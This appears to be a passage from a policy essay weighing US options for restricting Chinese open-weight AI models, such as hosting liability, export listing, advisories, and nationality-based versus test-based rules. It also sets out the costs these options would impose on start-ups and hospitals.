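American officials had been considering restrictions for more than a year. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach it caused. The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models unless the government granted a licence. A third option was an official warning against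 using Chinese models.

The hosting order would have come close to a ban. No company can guarantee that a large model is secure, whatever country it comes from, so a cautious cloud provider would have dropped Chinese models altogether. Hospitals and start-ups, which mostly rent computing, would therefore have lost access to them. The order would not have affected anyone running Kimi on a private computer, including a determined attacker.

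None of this had led to a blanket ban by mid-October. The September advisory publicised the distillation accusations but did not prohibit anyone from using the models.

Congress has considered a gentler approach, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It suits Nvidia and Amazon, which publish competing models, and leaves customers free to choose. The warnings would be more useful if the government also tested American models and published their faults, because a hospital that learns only about Qwen's weaknesses cannot tell whether Ergo is any better.

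### Whether nationality should count as well as type

The best argument for regulating developers differently by nationality is that a government can enforce its rules only against companies within its reach. The US government cannot make Moonshot test a model before publishing it in Beijing, so it can affect Chinese models only by regulating the American companies that host or use them.

Chinese models may also have faults that come from where they were made. In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI warned that security shortcomings and censorship could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. Running a model on an American computer keeps the user's data out of China but does not remove censorship that the developer trained into the weights, so a school that used the model to teach Chinese history would still encounter it.

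However, these faults vary among Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking attempts better than other open Chinese models, although it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Customers can learn about such differences from tests of each model, but not from the developer's nationality.

A developer's nationality is even less informative about deliberate misuse. Someone planning to attack a hospital could remove the refusals from either Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3, and a law against using Chinese software would not deter them.

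Honest users would bear the cost of a ban. At K3's price, a start-up that generates 2 billion tokens of output a month pays $30,000. If the nearest American model costs $25 per million tokens, a ban would raise the bill to $50,000. The extra $20,000 might be worth paying if the ban prevented attacks, but the ban would mostly move money from start-ups to American developers.

A law that treats Chinese models differently must also define which models are Chinese. Suppose a company in Ohio retrains Kimi K3 on medical records and publishes the result under its own name. If the law counts the new model as Chinese, officials have to trace the ancestry of many thousands of models on Hugging Face. If it counts the model as American, anyone can escape the law with a little retraining. Companies can also try to change nationality, as Manus did by moving to Singapore.

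Rules based on nationality make more sense for hosted services than for downloaded weights. A hosted service in China receives its customers' data and is subject to Chinese law, so an American agency has good reason to avoid it even if the model passes every test. That reason doesn't apply to downloaded weights, and most businesses would be better served by a security test that applies to models from every country.

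The exception is for uses where a hidden fault would be disastrous, such as running a power grid or a weapons system. Passing a test does not prove that a model is safe, and a rival government has more reason than most to want a weakness in such software. Excluding Chinese models from these uses is a reasonable precaution, and the American government can do it through its own purchasing and security rules without restricting anyone else.
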